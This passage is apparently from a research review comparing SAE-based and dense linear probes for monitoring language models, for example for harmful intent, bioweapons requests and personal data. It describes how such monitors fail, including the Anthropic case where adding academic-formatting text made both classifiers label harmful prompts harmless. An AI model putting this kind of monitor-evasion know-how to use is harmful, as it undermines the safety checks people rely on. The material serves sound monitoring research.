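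| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 lowers the OOD score from 0.999 to about 0.951, which raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from roughly one in a thousand to one in twenty. Results on the in-distribution test set gave almost no indication of this drop.

Because the dense probe scored 0.999, the best a sparse SAE probe could do here was essentially tie with it. Under the capacity argument, sparse probes should do better only where the dense probe has learned shortcuts that fail on the new text, and this one evidently hadn't learned any that mattered. The result therefore refutes the prediction that a dense probe for harmful intent would fail on these new jailbreaks, but it provides little evidence about which probe is better on data where the dense one does fail.

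Dense probes for harmful requests don't always do this well. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained them on four base models with 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts deliberately share alarming words with its unsafe ones. Tsatsos then tested them on OR-Bench, probably the same over-refusal benchmark that Smith and colleagues used. The probes separated toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

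The DeepMind OOD set mixes alarming but benign prompts with easier ones, which could mask a similar weakness, but only a small one. If the alarming prompts made up a tenth of the negatives, an overall AUROC of 0.999 would still require at least 0.99 on them. The gap between the studies' results more likely comes from their other differences. Smith and colleagues had nine times as many training examples, a chat model instead of base models, and a different kind of hard negatives. The OR-Bench labels also come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so other dense probes for harmful intent may not reach 0.999.

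### Shortcuts removed before training

The dense probe benefited somewhat from an SAE analysis of the dataset. In an early version, Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that differed most between the harmful and harmless prompts. One of the latents that best separated them fired on question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions, while Alpaca, the source of the harmless prompts, included questions. The two sources also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before training the probes they compared.

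The DeepMind team acknowledges that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, because a dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned the shortcuts and done worse on new text. They also think they could have found the problems without SAEs, given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

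Leaving the shortcuts in might not have favoured the sparse probes, though. The researchers noticed the question-mark latent because it separated the classes so well, and selection by class means would have picked it early on the original data for the same reason. This reverses the roles in the constructed example, because a single strong shortcut does more damage to a probe with few features than to a dense one. The cleaning may well have helped the sparse probes more. Testing this would require training both kinds of probe on the uncleaned data and comparing them.

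The episode does support using SAEs to inspect a dataset. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone, unless they had gone through the prompts by hand. They add that the SAE needn't belong to the model being monitored, because the fault is in the data. One could look for shortcuts with a small open model that already has SAEs, then train the probe on a larger model.

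### Why the sparse probes did worse

Both kinds of probe classified the in-distribution test set almost perfectly, so overfitting to noise can't explain the difference on new text. Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations and guess that several are true.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, although Smith and colleagues had assumed that it was. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE would lack the small set of latents that a $k$-sparse probe needs. The dense probe's success doesn't rule this out, and neither does the finding in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) that linear probes for harmful intent exceed an AUROC of 0.9 on held-out data, because a single direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts can be the sum of many directions, one for each kind of harm. The dense probe's success does count against a related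 idea, that harmful intent is too fuzzy and too dependent on the labellers' values to have a simple definition. If that were true, Smith and colleagues note, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise to other datasets.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that harm is spread across latents. It searched for the latents that cause Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse requests in seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and changing these had the largest effect on whether the model refused. Other latents were specific to some categories and seemed to represent the harmful content, such as violence or drugs. Suppressing these category-specific latents cut the activity of the shared refusal latents by about half, compared with 5% in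 Gemma and 19% in Llama for random latents. In these models, refusal is concentrated in a few latents, while harmful content activates different latents depending on the topic. That would explain why one latent is not enough to detect harmful intent and why adding more helps. However, the search began with latents that point in roughly the same direction as refusal, so it could have missed a general latent for harm that points in a different direction.

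The SAEs may also have learned the right concepts badly, with latents that miss some harmful requests or fire on texts that only resemble them. The original SAEs, from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, but not on conversations in which the model replied. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The labels and the language model stayed the same, so at least that half of the gap came from the original SAEs and not from the nature of harmful intent.

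The other half is harder to explain. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did about as well as fine-tuning, and so did reinitialising some of the latents before fine-tuning. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, which suggests the problem wasn't simply too few prompts of this kind. Smith and colleagues caution that their setup may be too noisy to show small improvements. Lowering the SAE's reconstruction error wouldn't necessarily help either, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

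The dictionary may also lack some of the directions that make up the true signal, so that a probe has to approximate them with the latents it has. The best evidence for this is that the probe on the SAE's reconstruction lost accuracy on new text even with no limit on the number of features. Chat fine-tuning reduced that loss only from 0.048 to 0.039, although it improved single latents a great deal. It may have mostly changed which latents represent harm and recovered little of the missing information. But an SAE could produce the same pattern without missing any directions altogether, if it approximated unfamiliar prompts less accurately than familiar ones.

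Finally, an SAE can learn latents for shortcuts. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and a latent for question marks is as useful for that as one for harmful intent. The question-mark latent shows that this happened with the original data. Smith and colleagues suggest discarding latents that look like shortcuts, but note that cleaning the data had much the same effect for both kinds of probe. Shortcut latents can explain the remaining gap only if subtler shortcuts survived the cleaning and the sparse probes relied on them more than the dense probe did.

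When labels don't distinguish a shortcut from the concept, one alternative is to choose latents by their effect on the model. Yeo and colleagues trained a sparse probe on plain harmful and harmless prompts, using only the refusal latents they had identified by intervention. They tested it on plain harmful prompts and on disguised ones that the model had complied with. On the disguised prompts, the sparse probe scored 0.85 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama, while a dense probe scored 0.52 and 0.03.

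Yeo and colleagues label a disguised harmful prompt harmless if the model complied with it, while Smith and colleagues would label it harmful, so this result does not contradict DeepMind's. The dense probe's 0.03 means that it called about 97% of Llama's disguised prompts harmful. By Smith and colleagues' labels, it would be right on all of those, and the sparse probe would be right on about a third of the prompts. For Gemma, the dense probe would be right on 48% and the sparse probe on 15%. The experiment is good evidence that a few well-chosen latents can track a model's decision to refuse, but not that they detect harm better than a dense probe.

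### Whether the experiment tested SAEs at all

The results led to an argument on X between Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote the study, and Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Nanda recalled the very ambitious early hopes that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He regarded OOD probing as a test of crispness and completeness, since an SAE with both properties should have done better.

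Marks disagreed. He expected that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into latents that people can understand. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a small set of sensible concepts. He saw this as a separate claim from any about SAEs, and considered the arguments for it somewhat weak. He still valued the negative result, but as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general.

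The constructed example supports Marks's objection, but only for $k$-sparse probes. Even though every feature in the example is known exactly, the one-feature probe drops to chance when the true signal is spread over 100 features and the shortcut vanishes. His objection doesn't cover the probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which lost accuracy even though its weights had no sparsity constraint. That loss counts against the SAE, and Marks accepts that poor reconstruction should lower one's opinion of SAEs in particular.

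Nanda replied that this experiment alone hadn't changed his mind. SAEs had also failed at other practical tasks, researchers kept finding defects in them, and the few successes felt niche and contrived. He also argued that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to the dense probe without matching it. The size of the gap bothered him because it implied to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. This argument depends on how many latents the probe uses. The gap was large with one latent, but the study's main text describes it as small with five or more, which is close to the outcome he said he would have accepted.

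Marks saw the result as a defeat for interpretability as a whole. He counts a linear probe used only as a classifier as a rival to interpretability, because its user doesn't need to understand the direction it has found. He thought a fair test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. His own group had done this with a classifier on a dataset of biographies in which gender was a shortcut. They removed the latents related to gender, without needing labelled data that isolated gender from the rest. He conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this dataset, which makes the success less impressive.

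A formula picked the latents for the $k$-sparse probes in the DeepMind test, so nobody made such choices. The data cleaning, however, was close to what Marks has in mind. People read the latents and recognised one as a shortcut, although they then changed the dataset instead of the probe.

A commenter on the study thought the comparison was inherently unfair to the SAE probes. If the positive examples all contain a concept and the negative examples differ only in lacking it, a linear probe should find the best linear representation of that concept in the activations. An SAE loses some information, and its latents are nearly linear functions of the activation, so a probe on those latents can learn only a subset of the rules available to the dense probe. A sparse probe can learn even fewer. The model's concept may also differ slightly from the one behind the labels. If a latent has a correlation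 of 0.98 with "harmful" as the benchmark defines it, a sparse probe that uses the latent will reproduce that mismatch.

This claim is a little too strong, because an SAE's encoder sets negative values to zero, which lets a combination of latents express some rules that no linear probe can. The main point still matches the arithmetic of the constructed example, but real training sets are rarely clean in this sense.

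The commenter also suggested that predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, would be a more informative test of SAEs than predicting a label that people have chosen. The experiment by Yeo and colleagues comes close to this test, and the sparse probe performed better in it.

### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

Along with these results, Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs, at least for the short term. This was a considerable change from an earlier progress update, in which the Google DeepMind team had said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them.

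Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also found negative results when using SAEs to steer models, make models unlearn things and do other kinds of probing. The few clear improvements over simpler methods mostly came from narrow tasks with easy concepts, such as recognising regular expressions. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing applications shouldn't be so hard to find. They still planned to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets, but moved their main research to other topics, including comparisons between related models and the study of models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive.

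The team continued working on SAEs and in December 2025 released *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a collection with SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes tools for the chat versions. The team also used Matryoshka training, a change to the training objective that Smith and colleagues had highlighted as a promising fix for some defects in SAEs.

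The team still has a negative view of the original hypothesis, and writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the prediction about sparse probes "by and large seems to have been false". It also writes that it learned far more from practical tests like this one than from measuring the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity in SAEs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

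Smith and colleagues had expected that linear probes could already monitor the most capable models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) supports this for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, linear probes were about as robust as language models fine-tuned as classifiers. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

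## Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers and the use of pooled features

Five months before Smith and colleagues published their negative result, a team at Anthropic reported a case in which probes on SAE latents did better than dense probes on unfamiliar text. The probes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. The team asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. It also called probes on raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters more than the benefits of SAE latents.

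### The probes and their test sets

Both probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The SAE probe had an L1 penalty and the dense probe an L2 penalty. Bricken and colleagues didn't fix the number of latents in advance, so the SAE probe's sparsity depended on how many weights the L1 penalty removed. They trained both probes on synthetic prompts and chose each penalty's strength on held-out synthetic prompts. They then tested the probes on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people.

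Anthropic ran the comparison on a small 18-layer transformer and on Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with a million latents for Sonnet. In the small model, SAE probes with max-pooling were about as good as dense probes on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. In Sonnet, max-pooled latents did best on the synthetic sets, but the dense probe did slightly better on the human-written prompts.

Adding synthetic text about biology to the SAE's own training data improved the SAE probe on every set except the human-written one. Max-pooling improved results on the synthetic sets, but reading only the last token worked better on the human-written prompts. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, but they suggest that max-pooling may overfit the probe to synthetic data because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

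Where the SAE probe did worse than the dense one, the team could close the gap by adding back what the SAE had lost. They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation, trained a separate classifier on the remainder, and gave its predictions to the SAE probe as an extra input. Surprisingly, a classifier trained on the remainder alone did about as well as one trained on the latents or the raw activations. The team guesses that the penalty used in training the SAE makes its latents fire too weakly, which leaves a faint copy of each one in the remainder, so the SAE may still have captured the relevant concepts.

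The SAE probe's best result came from a test on new formats, in which the team converted one of the synthetic sets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. On the converted prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the original versions. The probes also differed on a biology student's question about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The dense probe's classification changed between standard English and text-message shorthand, while the SAE probe labelled both versions harmless.

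Bricken and colleagues concluded that SAE probes may generalise better to other languages and formats. But translating a prompt changes its wording while keeping its content, including any spurious cues. A probe can therefore do well on translated prompts if its features still activate after translation, even if some of them have nothing to do with harm.

### The academic-formatting shortcut

At least one of the SAE probe's features was unrelated to harm. The team looked at the texts that activated the most important latents and found one that fired on instructions for formatting an academic publication. It had a large negative weight, so such instructions lowered the probe's harm score. In three of the synthetic sets, including the translated one, this latent fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless. The probe had learned a real pattern in its training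 data, but asking for journal formatting doesn't make a dangerous request safe.

When the team modified harmful prompts by adding text that activates this latent, both classifiers labelled almost all of them harmless. The dense probe had therefore learned the same shortcut, but nobody could have seen this from its weights. The team also looked for weaknesses using the raw dimensions with the largest weights, but the phrases they found this way were much less effective against either probe. This would make sense if a dense probe spreads the shortcut over many dimensions that each mean little on their own.

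The L1 penalty did not protect against the shortcut here, because a single latent represented it and predicted the label well. The lower half of the constructed example's table shows the same situation, in which the strong feature is the misleading one. The SAE probe's advantage was that people could read its latents and find the problem.

To remove the shortcut, Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero and retrained the SAE probe. The retrained probe did worse on all but two of the synthetic sets, and its accuracy on the human-written prompts didn't change. If the shortcut had existed only in the training data, removing it should not have hurt accuracy on the other sets, so they concluded that several of their datasets probably share it.

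The probe got worse on the translated set, among others, so part of the AUROC of 0.96 came from the shortcut. The dense probe had also learned the shortcut, and its lower score could mean that it was worse at recognising harm in Korean, academic formatting in Korean, or both. The result is decent evidence that SAE latents carry over to new formats, but weak evidence that a sparse probe avoids spurious correlations.

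### Why max-pooling suits latents better than raw dimensions

If a latent fires on mentions of a disease, its highest value over all tokens shows whether the text mentions a disease anywhere and how strongly the latent responded. A last-token probe has this information only if the model carried it forward to the last token.

Max-pooling over tokens makes less sense for raw activations, because their individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Suppose activations have two dimensions and a concept is present on a token when $x_1 + x_2$ is large. One text has two tokens with activations $(3,-3)$ and $(-3,3)$. Both sums are zero, so the concept is absent. Another text has activations $(3,3)$ and $(0,0)$, so the concept is present on its first token. Max-pooling each coordinate gives $(3,3)$ for both texts, so no probe on the pooled activations can tell them apart. A latent that computes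 $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ has a pooled value of 0 for the first text and 6 for the second.

Taking the maximum over tokens also makes a pooled coordinate depend on the length of the text. If a coordinate varies randomly from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, its expected maximum is about 1.5 over 10 tokens and 3.2 over 1,000. A probe on pooled coordinates can therefore pick up length, which may well be a shortcut. Latents are less affected because they are zero on most tokens, but a latent that fires by mistake on one token in a thousand still has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a text of 1,000 tokens, if the mistakes are independent.

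### The reply with attention pooling

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why their own SAE probes rarely beat dense ones when Anthropic's had. One possibility was that Anthropic had used a single task, which might happen to favour SAEs. They had no access to the data and couldn't check. Another was that Anthropic's baseline was too weak, since Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw dimensions as well as the latents. (This objection covers only part of the comparison, because the Anthropic team also tried last-token versions of both probes.)

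As a stronger baseline, Kantamneni and colleagues trained dense probes with attention pooling. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$. The probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ serves as the weights of an ordinary dense probe, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. If $q$ is zero, the probe averages all tokens equally. If one token's product with $q$ is 10 higher than that of each of 999 others, that token gets about 96% of the weight. The probe can find a short relevant passage in a long text, as max-pooled latents can, but it learns from the labels which direction to detect. It has only about twice as many weights as a last-token dense probe.

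The paper compares the methods on what it describes as 60 randomly chosen datasets, using SAE probes with 128 latents. SAE probes that read only the last token beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use attention pooling. The paper's results table lists only 46 datasets, and the percentages match small counts of 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

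The AUROCs for five of these datasets show how much the choice of baseline matters. The middle column gives the best AUROC among the SAE probes compared.

| Task | Dense, last token | Best SAE probe | Dense, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this New York place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is this hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does this tweet express sadness? | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
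| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is this text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The SAE probe outperforms the last-token probe on all five, but it outperforms the attention-pooled probe on only two, one of them by 0.002. Most of the apparent benefit of SAEs in this experiment therefore came from using more than one token.

However, the experiment's test texts came from the same sources as its training texts. It offers a good explanation for Anthropic's results on ordinary synthetic prompts, but not for the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 on translated ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested shifted text separately, with last-token probes, and the SAE probes usually did worse.

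Pooling can also matter more than capacity. *Speculative Probing* (2026) compared ways of detecting personal data hidden in documents of up to 2,048 tokens. A neural-network probe with 8.4 million weights, applied to a single pooled vector of raw activations, was 72% accurate. MultiMax, a probe that can respond to individual positions in the text, was 100% accurate with only 412,000 weights. The test set had just 100 documents, so MultiMax's true accuracy may be lower, but a gap of 28 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. The larger probe failed because pooling had diluted the signal from the relevant passage before the probe was applied.

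### OpenAI's test of activation monitoring

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested Anthropic's method on a version of GPT-4o. The four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, telling whether the model's answer to a factual question was wrong, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The harassment and violence tasks used 2,610 passages labeled by experts. The factual questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI built to be difficult for GPT-4o.

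Their SAE had 512,000 latents, with about 64 active per token. They fine-tuned it on conversations but, unlike Anthropic, not on text related to the tasks. For each task they max-pooled the latents, kept the 1,000 with the largest gap between class means, and fitted a logistic regression. The exact number of latents kept made little difference. With enough training data, a probe on just 10 latents was competitive at detecting harassment.

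On most of the tasks, the max-pooled SAE probe did better than a dense probe on the last token. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when a company has the resources to train an SAE but not to run extra computation on every text. Max-pooling greatly improved probes on SAE latents but worsened probes on raw activations, as expected from the argument about coordinates.

The dense baseline was fairly weak, though. Tillman and Mossing knew of earlier work in which attention-based probes had done well, but they didn't train one. They also tried averaging the activations over all tokens, which worked much worse than using the last token's. The comparison doesn't show whether the SAE or the pooling caused the improvement, but three of their other findings suggest it was largely the pooling.

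On film reviews, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than last-token methods when training data were scarce. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better. Tillman and Mossing think the model gathers most of the information about sentiment at the end of a review, so pooling mainly adds noise from the other tokens.

They also tested a method they call prompted probing. They appended a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token of the combined text. This requires running the model again, but it needed the fewest labelled examples and roughly matched the SAE probe when examples were plentiful. Combining the two methods did not substantially improve results. They explain this by saying that the question makes the model collect the relevant information at the last token, which max-pooling does in a different way.

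Finally, they max-pooled the latents' values from before the SAE's activation function, which sets most latents to zero, and got about the same results. These values are linear functions of the residual stream and are rarely zero. The SAE therefore helped by supplying good directions to pool over, and the sparsity of its latents on each token hardly mattered. A dense probe that learns its own direction, scores every token and then pools the scores might do equally well.

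Tillman and Mossing also tested two distribution shifts on the harassment and violence data, from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations with several turns. They compared the out-of-distribution performance of probes that did equally well in distribution. In two of the four cases, both on the language shift, the SAE probe did worse than the last-token dense probe. All the methods performed more similarly on conversations. Prompted probing matched or beat the dense probe in all four cases.

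This is the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated prompts. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's translated set kept the content of its original prompts, including the formatting shortcut, whereas OpenAI's non-English passages had their own content. Anthropic had also trained its SAE on extra text about biology. In addition, the OpenAI results are noisy, since the whole test set for harassment had only 149 positive examples before the split by language. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to conclude that SAE latents generally carry over to other languages.

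### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agent

The strongest published result for SAE probes on new text comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that detects personal data in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before processing the messages further. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train on synthetic messages instead of real ones.

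Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the agent's main model and read Llama's residual stream at layer 12. Goodfire had trained the SAE, which had 32,768 latents, on English and Japanese text. The probes classified every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire tested them on synthetic messages like those used in training, on a mixture that included synthetic messages closer in format to real ones, and on real messages in both languages. The main measure was recall, the share of personal data items that a probe detects, because missing one was the most serious error.

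The SAE probe had the highest recall of all the probes on real messages, and its recall fell much less between synthetic and real data than that of the probe on raw activations. Goodfire reports an F1 score (a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct) of 96%, compared with 51% when it prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. This shows that probes can work far better than prompting a small model, but it doesn't compare SAE probes with dense ones.

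The baselines were stronger than in the OpenAI study. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, on both SAE latents and raw activations. A random forest worked best on the latents and XGBoost on the raw activations, so Goodfire used those. It also trained attention probes on both kinds of input and tuned them extensively. Under the shift, the attention probes did better than XGBoost on raw activations but worse than the SAE probe. The task requires a separate prediction for each token, so max-pooling over a whole message can't explain the SAE probe's advantage either.

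The form of the classifier might explain part of it. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, so it works better when each input has a meaning than when the meaning lies in combinations of inputs. Bricken and colleagues had also found that trees did better on latents than on raw activations in their bioweapons data, although logistic regression beat both. If Goodfire chose XGBoost for its score on synthetic data, a plain linear probe might have lost less on real messages, since the model that fits the training distribution best doesn't necessarily generalise best.

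The result isn't evidence for using few features either, because a random forest can draw on any of the 32,768 latents.

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probe beat the probe on raw activations and offers several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than those in earlier studies. The dictionary was small, with 8 latents per dimension of the residual stream instead of the more common 32, and Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts into narrower latents that generalise worse. Earlier studies had also classified whole prompts, mostly in English. Language seems important, because the SAE probe didn't beat the raw-activation probe on English-only synthetic data but did on Japanese and on the mixture of languages. But when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled part of the training data, the SAE probes generally held up better in English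 too.

Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* presents the same project as a customer story for Ember, its interpretability platform, so Goodfire had a commercial interest in showing that SAEs work. In February 2026 it announced raising $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Rakuten's messages are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test on real data, the part of the study most relevant here.

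Goodfire also reported that a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and beat it when finding half of the tokens was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. The episode notes for Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, are also less favourable to SAEs than the Rakuten study. They list personal data, along with hallucination and harmful intent, among the detection tasks where SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

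## Tests across 113 classification datasets and on unanswerable questions

To learn whether sparse probes fall short in general or only on a handful of concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. They varied the tasks widely to avoid testing SAEs only where SAEs looked promising. The tasks range from easy ones, such as detecting the phrase "blood pressure" in a text, to ones that would be hard for people, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page.

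The probes used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, and the five baselines used the raw activation. Two baselines are logistic regressions, one on the whole activation and one on its main principal components. The others are XGBoost, a small neural network, and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts.

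With plenty of clean, balanced training data, the SAE probes did worse than the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation. On almost every dataset, the SAE probe improved as they added latents, up to the maximum they tried, 512. SAEs that keep more latents active on each token also made better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. So sparsity reduced accuracy somewhat even when the kind of text was the same in training and testing.

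The researchers thought SAE probes might still outperform dense probes when dense probes are hard to train, because a small set of meaningful latents could make up for the information the SAE loses. They tested four such conditions: few training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test text that differs from the training text.

### The quiver of arrows

Someone who needs a probe can train several kinds and keep the one that does best on validation data. The "quiver of arrows" test measures what SAE probes add to such a collection. For any set of methods $P$, let $p^*(P)$ be the method with the highest validation AUROC. If $B$ contains the five baselines and $S$ the SAE probes, the gain from having SAE probes is

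$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big)$$

Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, with an AUROC of 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.91. Adding the SAE probe to the candidates means it is selected instead of logistic regression, and the gain is −0.01. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.92 on validation data, logistic regression would still have been selected and the gain would have been zero. The SAE probe's test score affects the gain only if the probe has the highest validation score.

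| Condition | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain on average at any training size |
| Imbalanced classes | Quiver | No meaningful gain on average at any ratio |
| Wrong training labels | 128-latent probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain on average at any share of wrong labels |
| Shifted text | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often a lower AUROC |

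The quiver test assumes that the validation data resemble the test data. This assumption fails when labels are wrong, because the errors affect the validation set too, and when the test text is deliberately shifted. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared single probes directly in those two conditions.

The selection procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in each condition, so they had a chance to help. With very few examples, many methods ranked the validation texts perfectly, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. However, the test is biased against adding SAE probes, because each additional probe is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probes still did worse. The results for the first three conditions also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

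The result for small training sets is the most surprising given the theory. A 16-sparse probe has a much lower VC dimension than a dense probe, so it should need fewer labels. It may not have helped because cross-validation had already chosen a penalty strong enough to limit the dense probe's effective capacity. Another possible reason is that a small sample gives little evidence about which latents to select. If 131,072 features had independent random values, about 280 of them would perfectly separate six positive texts from six negative ones. Real latents are mostly zero, which lowers that number, but a selection rule can still easily choose a latent that separates the training texts by chance instead of a relevant one.

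Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The later designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Eight datasets with shifted text

For the fourth condition, the researchers trained probes on eight of their datasets as usual, then tested each probe on 300 examples of a different kind of text. They used three methods to get these examples, creating some and borrowing others.

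For two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one text logically supports another, they used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the originals. For the three tasks that ask whether a text contains a certain phrase ("living room", "social security" or "control group"), they changed the language. For the last three, which ask whether a historical figure is male, American or a politician, they altered the names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters.

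Logistic regression often beat the SAE probe on the new text, and the SAE probe did especially poorly on the politician, "living room" and logical-support tasks. In an earlier version of the experiment, most differences were within the margin of error, and SAE probes clearly lost only on the translated tasks. The evidence that sparse probes do worse is therefore strongest for changes of language. For the other shifts, it mainly shows that they have no advantage. Smith and colleagues had also found no advantage on new jailbreaks.

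The paper names the SAE it used for this comparison, which has about 131,000 latents, but doesn't give the value of $k$. The earlier version used 100 latents, and the follow-up analysis of the failures used 8.

### Why the sparse probes failed

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The selected latents might reflect spurious correlations in the training data, or they might reflect the right concept but stop working when the text changes.

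To test the first explanation, the researchers selected the eight latents with the largest gap between class means for each of the three tasks on which the SAE probes had done poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the eight by relevance to the task and was told to rank a latent lower if it looked spurious given the planned change in the text. The researchers trained separate probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If shortcuts were the problem, leaving out the low-ranked latents should improve accuracy on the shifted text.

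Pruning from eight latents to one raised OOD AUROC by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on logical support. For the politician task, the preprint states that pruning increased AUROC by 0.077, but concludes from this that the task needs all eight latents, and its appendix lists the task as one where pruning failed. That conclusion makes sense only if AUROC fell by 0.077, so "increases" is probably a mistake.

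Even the two gains are small compared with the loss they would have to explain. On French text, the top-ranked latent for "living room" has an AUROC of 0.640, which is 0.024 higher than the eight-latent probe's, at about 0.616. In English, that latent alone solves the task almost perfectly, so removing the other seven recovered only about 6% of the drop. The gain could also be partly chance, because an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.03 with 300 test examples, if half of them are positive. Testing both probes on the same examples does reduce the noise in the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that shortcuts weren't the main cause of the failure.

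The AUROCs of the eight latents show how well o1's ranking worked.

| What the latent responds to, according to its description | o1's rank | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations, times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Travel and tourist attractions | 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
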